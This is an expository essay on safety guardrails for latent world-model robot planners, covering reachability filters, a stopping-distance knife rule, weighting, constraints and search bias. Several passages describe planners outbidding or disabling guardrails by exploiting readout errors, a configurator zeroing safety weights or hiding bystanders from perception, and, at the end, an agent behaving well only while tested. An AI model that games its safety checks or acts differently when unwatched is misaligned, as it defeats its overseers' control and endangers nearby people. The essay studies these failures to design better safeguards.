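The best-developed safety terms on latent states come from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy. In their experiment with a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, the safety term runs on DINO-WM, one of the world models otherwise used to plan towards goal images.

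Their method has two steps. First, a classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to give positive values for safe latent states and negative ones for failures, here sweets on the table. Recognising a spill isn't enough, though, because by then it is too late. The second step therefore computes a value V for every state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(next z) that any action can reach }

Suppose the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. No sweets have fallen yet, so ℓ is +1. V is −1 at a spill, so if every available action now leads to one, V is already −1. If the arm is instead holding the bag level and can keep it there, V stays at +1. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action if V would fall below a small threshold.

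In LeCun's terms, ℓ is a cost term with a learned readout, and V serves as the trainable critic. LeCun's costs add up, so a good outcome later can compensate for a bad moment, whereas V takes the minimum over time, so the worst moment determines its value. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. V became negative at step 14, when the outer blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

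The real arm needed 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. People marked the failures by hand, although Nakamura and colleagues think a vision-language model could do this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) extended the method to cases where the world model's predictions are unreliable.

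| Task | Failures without a filter | With the basic filter | With the uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from between two others (simulated) | 36% of 50 | 20% | (not tested) |
| Lifting an open bag of Skittles (real arm) | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | (not tested) |
| Pulling the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 41% of 1,000 | 30% | 20% |

Three of the four remaining Skittles failures involved losing a single sweet. These are real improvements, but a filter that still allows a failure in one run out of five is not nearly good enough for tasks involving a knife.

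The Skittles filter still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, but the world model had not learned how the stiffer bags move. If so, even a perfect readout would not have prevented the spills, because the prediction it read was wrong.

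Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a forbidden area. When the planner simulated driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place on the other side. The prediction looked normal, so checking whether the predicted state was familiar would not have caught the error. Seo and colleagues instead train several predictors and measure how much their predictions differ at each step. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the step as a failure. In the block-pulling task, this cut failures by a third compared with the basic filter, but the filter overrode the controller on about 38% of steps instead of 7%, and 8% of runs ended without a result instead of 1%.

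The threshold is guaranteed only to keep false alarms rare on familiar steps. It isn't guaranteed to catch an unfamiliar danger, since nobody has examples of it to calibrate with. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adjusts the safety filter's caution while the robot works. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the next observation produces. As the errors grow, it checks a wider range of possible states and uses the worst safety value among them. This should help with a stiffer bag once the arm has begun to move it, but not with the first unexpected movement.

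### The knife rule as a function

Under LeCun's knife rule, a robot must not swing its arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife. The earlier formula counted only people within 1.5 metres, so a person at 1.49 metres was classed as in danger and a person at 1.51 metres as safe at any speed. A better version is based on whether the robot could stop in time.

Let D be the gap between the nearest person and the closest point of the arm or blade. The gap the robot needs is

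R = v·t + v²/(2b) + w·(t + v/b) + m

where v is the hand's speed, t the robot's reaction time, b its braking rate, w the speed at which a person might walk towards it, and m a spare margin. The first two parts are how far the hand travels before it stops, and the third is how far the person travels meanwhile. The cost is max(0, R − D).

In this invented example, t is 0.2 seconds, b is 5 metres per second squared, and w is 1.6 metres per second. The margin is 0.1 metres for an empty hand and 0.5 metres for a knife. Someone is standing 1.2 metres away.

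| | Gap needed (metres) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Empty hand at 1 metre per second | 1.04 | 0 |
| Knife at 1 metre per second | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Knife at 0.25 metres per second | 0.96 | 0 |

The robot may gesture with an empty hand but must slow down when holding the knife, which is roughly what LeCun asks for. As with the earlier formula, the planner may need readouts of the person's position, which determines D, and of whether the object is a knife.

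If the readout for D is 25 centimetres too high and gives 1.45 metres, the cost of the fast knife movement drops to zero. The designers can add another 25 or 50 centimetres to the margin, but then the robot will often slow down for people who are in no danger. They will need an even larger margin if the planner's search tends to find states where the readout is wrong.

They also have to settle what each word covers:

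| Part of the rule | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| "People" | Whether a hand at the edge of the picture counts, or a mannequin, or someone behind glass |
| "Near" | Whether to measure from the hand or the blade, and how fast a person might approach |
| "Swing" | Whether the short, quick strokes of chopping carrots count |
| "Holding" | Whether a knife on a tray counts, or one wrapped in a towel |
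| "Knife" | Whether to include scissors, butter knives, broken glass or a pan of hot oil |
| "Especially" | How much larger the margin should be |
| Doubt | What to do if the readout gives a 20% chance that the object is a knife |
| Hidden people | Whether to assume that someone may come through a closed door |
| Exceptions | Whether the robot may hand the knife to a cook, or move fast to catch a falling child |
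| Strength | Whether the rule is an absolute limit or a penalty that other terms can outweigh |

If the designers averaged the two margins, weighted by probability, a 20% chance of a knife would give a margin of 0.18 metres, which is far too small if the object is a knife. It would be safer to use the full knife margin whenever the chance of a knife is above a few per cent.

These are mostly ordinary engineering decisions that a team could make in a few weeks of argument and testing. Exceptions are the hardest because there is no clear point at which to stop listing them.

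Writing the rule as a formula also avoids having to train a classifier on accidents. The Skittles filter learned from 150 spills, but a classifier for stabbings can't be trained that way because nobody can collect the examples. The formula needs labels only for its separate inputs, and these can be collected safely. People can stand at measured distances from a stationary arm, and the arm can hold real knives in an empty room. The world model still has to predict scenes that combine a person, a knife and a fast arm, which it may never have seen together. Seo and colleagues' car shows how such predictions can go wrong.

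The probing studies above cover fingertips, grippers, cubes and blocks, so they don't show how well a JEPA planner could recover D. The paired scenes from Mootz and colleagues suggest an easy first test. A team with an existing planner could photograph the same kitchen with a person standing in two places, encode both pictures, and check whether the latent states differ by more than noise.

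## Whether a guardrail holds when a planner searches against it

Suppose the readouts work, and a planner can predict how close a knife will come to the nearest person at every step of every plan. The knife rule can still fail if another cost outweighs it, or if the planner finds a plan whose danger the readout misses.

### How an urgent task outbids the knife rule

A robot has to take a knife across a kitchen, past someone standing 1.2 metres from its route. The task costs 1 for every second until delivery. If the robot hurries past at 1 metre per second, the stopping-distance formula gives a knife cost of 0.24 at each of two steps, or 0.48 in all. If it slows down near the person, the knife cost is zero but the delivery takes 10 seconds instead of 4. The designers have given the rule a weight of 20. (The times and weights are invented.)

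| Plan | Task cost | Knife cost, weighted | Total | Total if the task's weight doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry past | 4 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Slow down | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The robot normally slows down. If someone needs the knife urgently and the configurator doubles the weight on the task, the robot hurries past, even though the knife rule and its weight haven't changed.

A larger weight would prevent this. The robot slows down if the rule's weight is more than 12.5 times the task's. More generally, if M is the most any task can gain by breaking a rule, and m is the smallest violation worth preventing, a weight above M/m is enough. But M is hard to know when the task cost is a distance between latent states, because that distance has no physical unit. Chen (2026) warns in *When More Planning Hurts* that such scores are comparable only within one model, so designers might have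 to find a new weight whenever the model changes.

### What the configurator can switch off

LeCun made the terms of the intrinsic cost immutable, but the configurator sets their weights, so it can switch off a guardrail by giving that term a weight of zero. He warned only against complicated reweighting, but this can happen even in a plain weighted sum.

Whether the configurator would do so depends on how it learns, which LeCun leaves open. If training simply lowers the total cost F, the effect of a weight uᵢ on F is

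∂F/∂uᵢ = ICᵢ(s[1]) + … + ICᵢ(s[T])

For any plan with some knife cost, this is positive, so training lowers the weight on the knife rule. Training for fast deliveries would have a similar effect, because the knife crosses the kitchen in 4 seconds at any weight below 12.5. Freezing the intrinsic cost was supposed to prevent this kind of drift, but the weights can still change.

Designers could fix the weights on the guardrails and let the configurator change only the other weights. Some drives need flexible weights, since a firefighting robot has to tolerate heat that a kitchen robot should avoid.

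Even if the weights were fixed, the configurator could still disable a rule through perception. In LeCun's design, the configurator also primes perception to extract whatever is relevant to the current task. If it primes perception for a delivery to extract worktops and drawers but not bystanders, the knife rule receives a state without people and returns zero. Designers would have to protect part of perception from the configurator too.

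### Constraints, priorities and barriers

Designers can also change how the task and the rule combine, so that better task performance can't outweigh a violation. Let J be a plan's task cost, and let g be the spare distance in a state, which is the distance between the person and the knife minus the distance the robot needs to stop. The state obeys the rule if g is at least 0. Let V be the plan's total violation, the sum of max(0, −g) over its steps.

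| Remedy | What the planner solves | If every plan breaks the rule | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Minimise J, subject to g ≥ 0 at every step | No solution | None from a pass-or-fail check; usable if g is smooth and the solver handles constraints |
| Strict priority | Find the lowest possible V, then minimise J among the plans that reach it | Picks the least bad plan | The task may change the plan only in directions that don't raise V |
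| Barrier | Minimise J − μ × (sum of log g over the steps) | Undefined | Smooth inside the limit, but very steep near it |

A hard constraint applies however urgent the task is. Hurrying past gives g = −0.24, so the planner discards that plan. The drawback is that sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint. The stopping formula requires a gap of 0.82 metres even when a robot with a knife is motionless, so if someone walks up to within 0.7 metres, every plan violates the constraint at its first step.

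A strict priority order still gives an answer in that case, because the planner looks for the plan that ends the violation soonest. It works badly for rules whose violation never reaches zero. If the rule were "stay as far from people as possible", one more centimetre of distance would take priority over any delivery, and the robot would stay in a corner instead of making deliveries. Noise in a readout causes a similar problem, since a meaningless difference of 0.001 in V would decide which plan is chosen. Designers can ignore differences below some tolerance, but the planner can then give up that much on the rule to do better on the task. Designers also have to rank the rules against each other.

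A number μ sets how strongly the barrier repels the robot. At the slow plan's spare distance of 24 centimetres, the barrier adds 1.4μ to the cost of each step. It adds 4.6μ at 1 centimetre and 6.9μ at 1 millimetre. The cost has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that an urgent enough task could still bring the robot within a millimetre of the line. That is acceptable only if the required gap already includes a generous margin. At 1 millimetre the slope is 1,000μ per metre, so steep that a planner that follows gradients can easily overshoot into the forbidden region, where the logarithm is undefined.

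Sampling-based planners have further problems. The cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-cost candidates and uses only their order. *SOAR* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the total cost therefore leaves the search unchanged. If the planner keeps 30 of 300 candidates and only 12 of the 300 are safe, the other 18 places go to unsafe candidates, whether their penalty is a thousand or infinity. Those 18 then help determine where the planner samples next. The proof doesn't cover model predictive path integral control (MPPI), another common sampling method, which weights candidates by the size of their costs.

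The cross-entropy method then carries out the average of the last surviving candidates, a plan it has never scored. If half of them pass a person on the left and half on the right, the average may go straight through the person. Kim and colleagues deal with both problems by applying their parking shield to every candidate during the search and again to the final average. If stopping immediately would itself break a rule, the algorithm reports failure.

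All these methods check only the states the model predicts. Kim and colleagues' guarantee applies at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions, and their vehicles can move up to 30 centimetres in that time.

### Constrained planners in learned world models

The parking experiments also include a planner with a penalty instead of a shield. It predicts the clearance to the nearest obstacle and adds a large, finite penalty when the predicted clearance is negative.

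| Setting | Unsafe trials with the penalty | Unsafe trials with the shield | Success with the penalty | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 0% | 29.2% | 84.4% |
| Tractor and trailer | 41.7% | 0% | 35.4% | 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic | 12.5% | 0% | 57.3% | 99.0% |

The two planners also use different readouts, so the penalty can't account for the whole difference. A narrower comparison removed only the shield's allowance for prediction errors. Violations returned in the first two settings, and success with the trailer fell to 72.9%. A hard constraint is therefore not enough if the planner applies it to a slightly wrong prediction.

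Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build a similar allowance into a planner that uses gradients. They train a checker c(z) to give positive scores to permitted latent states and negative scores to forbidden ones. They then raise the pass mark η until the checker wrongly passes only a chosen small share of forbidden images. The planner requires

c(z) ≥ η

not only for the states it predicts but for every state that its usual prediction errors could produce. It also has to stay in a region of latent space that resembles the calibration data. In one task, an arm had to move a cube without lifting it above a certain height. Nath and colleagues report that the method improved both safety and goal-reaching compared with other planners.

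Stricter guarantees need more data. The method divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps of a plan, so a 5% chance over 25 steps leaves 0.2% for each step. Calibrating an error bound at that level takes at least 499 recorded transitions. With fewer, the formula returns an infinite bound and no plan can pass.

### Why a search favours underestimated costs

A planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to pick plans whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two plans each really cost 5, and the readout for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal odds. In three cases out of four, at least one plan appears to cost 4, and in the remaining case both appear to cost 6. The lower estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5, although both plans cost 5. With ten such plans, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 4.

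The danger for a guardrail is that the planner will estimate a lower cost for a harmful plan than for the best safe one. Suppose the best safe plan costs 10 and the planner estimates this correctly. Each harmful plan costs 10 plus a penalty of 3 or 5, and the planner's estimate of that total has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Harmful plans the planner compares | Chance that at least one looks cheaper, penalty of 3 | Same, penalty of 5 |
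|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 9,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.3% |

A search with 30 rounds of 300 candidates compares 9,000 plans. The arithmetic is the same for a hard constraint, with the safety margin in place of the penalty. Increasing the margin from three to five standard deviations almost removes the problem, provided that errors are independent and rarely large. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that when planners minimise latent distance, the search concentrates on actions that the model's errors happen to favour.

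Agents that learn by trial and error have a related problem. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, study agents that have to earn rewards while keeping the total cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Such an agent learns a function Q that estimates the future cost of each action. If the estimates contain random errors ε that average zero, then

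E[min (Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

where E is the average over the errors and the minimum is over actions. This is the two-plan example in general form. Training repeats the step many times and uses earlier underestimates to compute later ones, so the bias accumulates.

To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two established methods with the real costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost in a range of environments. The agents therefore took actions that looked safe and brought high rewards but exceeded the cost limit.

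Their remedy adds what they call an "intrinsic cost". The agent remembers unsafe states it has visited, and the cost rises when the current state resembles them. Adding this cost reduced violations considerably with little loss of reward. Unlike LeCun's intrinsic cost, it comes from experience and changes as the memory changes, so the agent has to reach an unsafe state before the cost can help it avoid similar ones.

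The bias matters more for LeCun's trainable critic. In its simplest form, the critic learns from costs that occurred after a stored state. It takes no minimum, so it should avoid the bias. But LeCun also lets the memory store states that the agent only imagined while planning. A planner that favours underestimated costs would fill the memory with states that look better than they are, and the critic would learn from them.

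### What happens as the search narrows

A planner's first sampled plans differ a lot, so even a rough cost can separate good ones from bad. After many rounds the plans are similar, and the cost has to detect small differences. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well latent distance does this on Push-T.

They took candidate plans from the start, middle and end of a 30-round search and ran each one in the simulator. They then ranked the plans by predicted latent distance to the goal and by real distance, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over 15 pairs of start and goal.

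| Model | First round | Middle of the search | Final survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Same, trained to recover actions from pairs of states | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Same, also trained to predict demonstrated actions towards a goal | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

By the end, latent distance was no better than chance at ordering the plans in any of the models. Wang and colleagues also derive a condition that explains why this can happen. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between a and b, and the error in the predicted final state is at most e. Two plans with real costs c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is lower, are certain to stay in the right order if

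a × c₂ > b × c₁ + 2e

With a = 1, b = 1.5, e = 0.5 and c₁ = 2, the other plan must have a cost above 4. This condition is easy to meet in the first round, when some plans have a cost of 10, but it fails when all the surviving plans have costs between 2 and 3.

Better training helps mostly at the start. In Wang and colleagues' study, the extra training raised success on Push-T from 49% to 93% after one pass through the data, although linear readouts recovered the same information about equally well from both models. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a larger gain on its easy setting, where a change in training raised the first-round correlation from about zero to 0.84. A guardrail therefore needs both a readable state and a cost that ranks plans correctly.

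The low correlation at the end of the search may matter little if all the remaining candidates are good. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found much the same weakness in two released models, but more search still helped. On Push-T, increasing the search from 5 rounds of 64 candidates to 30 rounds of 300 raised one model's success with a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. In a maze, replanning then raised success from 77% to 91%, although the top-scored final candidate was no more likely to succeed than a random one.

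A robot that misses its goal can replan and try again, but replanning can't undo the injury if the robot cuts someone. Success at reaching goals is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail would hold.

To test how much prediction errors mattered, Zhang and Li also scored the planner's final candidates by the images those plans actually produced instead of the predicted states. On a scale where 0 is always choosing the best candidate and 1 is choosing at random, the loss fell from 0.61 to 0.06 in the maze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. So a perfect world model would fix most of the ranking errors in the maze, while on Push-T most of them come from the cost. A guardrail could also fail because of either prediction errors or a flawed cost.

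### When more search makes plans worse

Some planners get worse as they search longer. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the planner's current plan after each round of search. With DINO-WM in two rooms divided by a wall, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one case, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

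In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Chen saw a weaker effect with a different kind of planner, which succeeded 9, 8 and 7 times out of 16 when given 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement at one decision. Both losses came from the same scene, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

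The obvious defences did not work very well. When Tian and colleagues limited actions to the range in the training data, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37% in the two-room task. It stayed at 16% in a cube task, because the failed plans combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. Measuring how unfamiliar the predicted final state was didn't help either, since nearly all the bad plans ended in predicted states that looked as familiar as real images. A guardrail that relies on keeping predicted states within a familiar region, as Nath and colleagues' planner partly does, may therefore miss bad plans too.

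A different check worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total of the actions taken between two successive states. The planner adds a penalty when a plan's actions don't match the total the network infers from the plan's predicted states. Success in the two rooms rose from 39% to 76% after the full 30 rounds, and planning time increased by at most 3.1% on any task. Part of the original fault came from position labels that didn't match the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%. Engineers can therefore repair at least some of these failures without a new theory.

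Statistical guarantees need similar care. Kim and colleagues calibrated their error margins on 1,000 recorded drives to cover at least 95% of cases. For each decision with the trailer, their planner samples 3,840 candidates. If these behaved like the recorded drives, up to 192 could have errors outside the margins, and the planner might favour those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover all the candidates at once. Their 288 trials without a violation suggest that this did little harm in practice, but are also compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

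### A test that could decide between the views

None of these experiments tests a fixed set of drives and guardrails on tasks designed to break them. A team could run such a test in a simulated kitchen, where nobody can get hurt and the simulator records every real distance. The module would contain a battery term, the knife rule as a hard constraint, and one of LeCun's social terms, joy in people nearby, computed by a frozen classifier. For comparison, the team would also run the same planner with a cost learned from people's choices between plans, which people would keep updating on a schedule, and with standing conditions that an operator attaches to each request.

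The designers would freeze the module before a second team wrote the tasks. In one task, someone urgently needs a knife at the far end of a crowded room. In another, a diabetic guest is delighted by every slice of cake the robot brings. The testers would then make the search 10 and 100 times larger and add people and objects missing from the training data, such as a wheelchair user and a carving fork. Finally, they would retrain the encoder. The designers could then refit the readouts from stored examples but not change the rules.

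Testers can use the simulator to check the battery and knife terms. For the social term, people who don't know the classifier's scores would have to watch recordings and judge how the robot treated the guests. The testers could also use Tian and colleagues' method of counting how often an early plan obeys a rule but the final plan breaks it. They would need to measure completed tasks too, because a robot can avoid most violations by not moving. About 3,000 trials without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

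The designers would get one repair after each stage, followed by new tasks. The views make different predictions:

| Stage | The module is only delayed | Nobody knows what to write | The cost should be learned or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting tasks | All three terms hold after ordinary repairs | Battery and knife terms hold; the robot keeps serving cake | The fixed social term fails; the learned cost copes better |
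| 100 times more search | Violations stay rare once margins allow for errors | The social term fails in new ways after each repair, and so does the learned cost | Updates correct the learned cost faster than the search finds its errors |
| Unfamiliar scenes | Failures fall as the team adds data | More data helps the knife rule but not the social term | The updated cost adapts; the frozen one does not |
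| Retrained encoder | Refitting the readouts restores every term | Refitting restores the knife rule; the social term still rewards the wrong thing | Supplied conditions carry over more easily than the fixed module |

The social term is the most informative part, because the battery term, and probably the knife rule, should work under both the delay view and Byrnes's view. If the fixed social term held through all four stages with a single repair, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. If only the learned cost held, that would favour learning. If both failed under stronger search, that would support Byrnes's claim that nobody yet knows what to write.

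Passing the test would still show only that the guardrail holds against planners of roughly the strength tested. Byrnes's most serious worry is an agent that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends, which a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can't do. The team would have to repeat the test as planners became able to look days ahead, and include tasks in which the robot could gain by waiting until nobody was watching.
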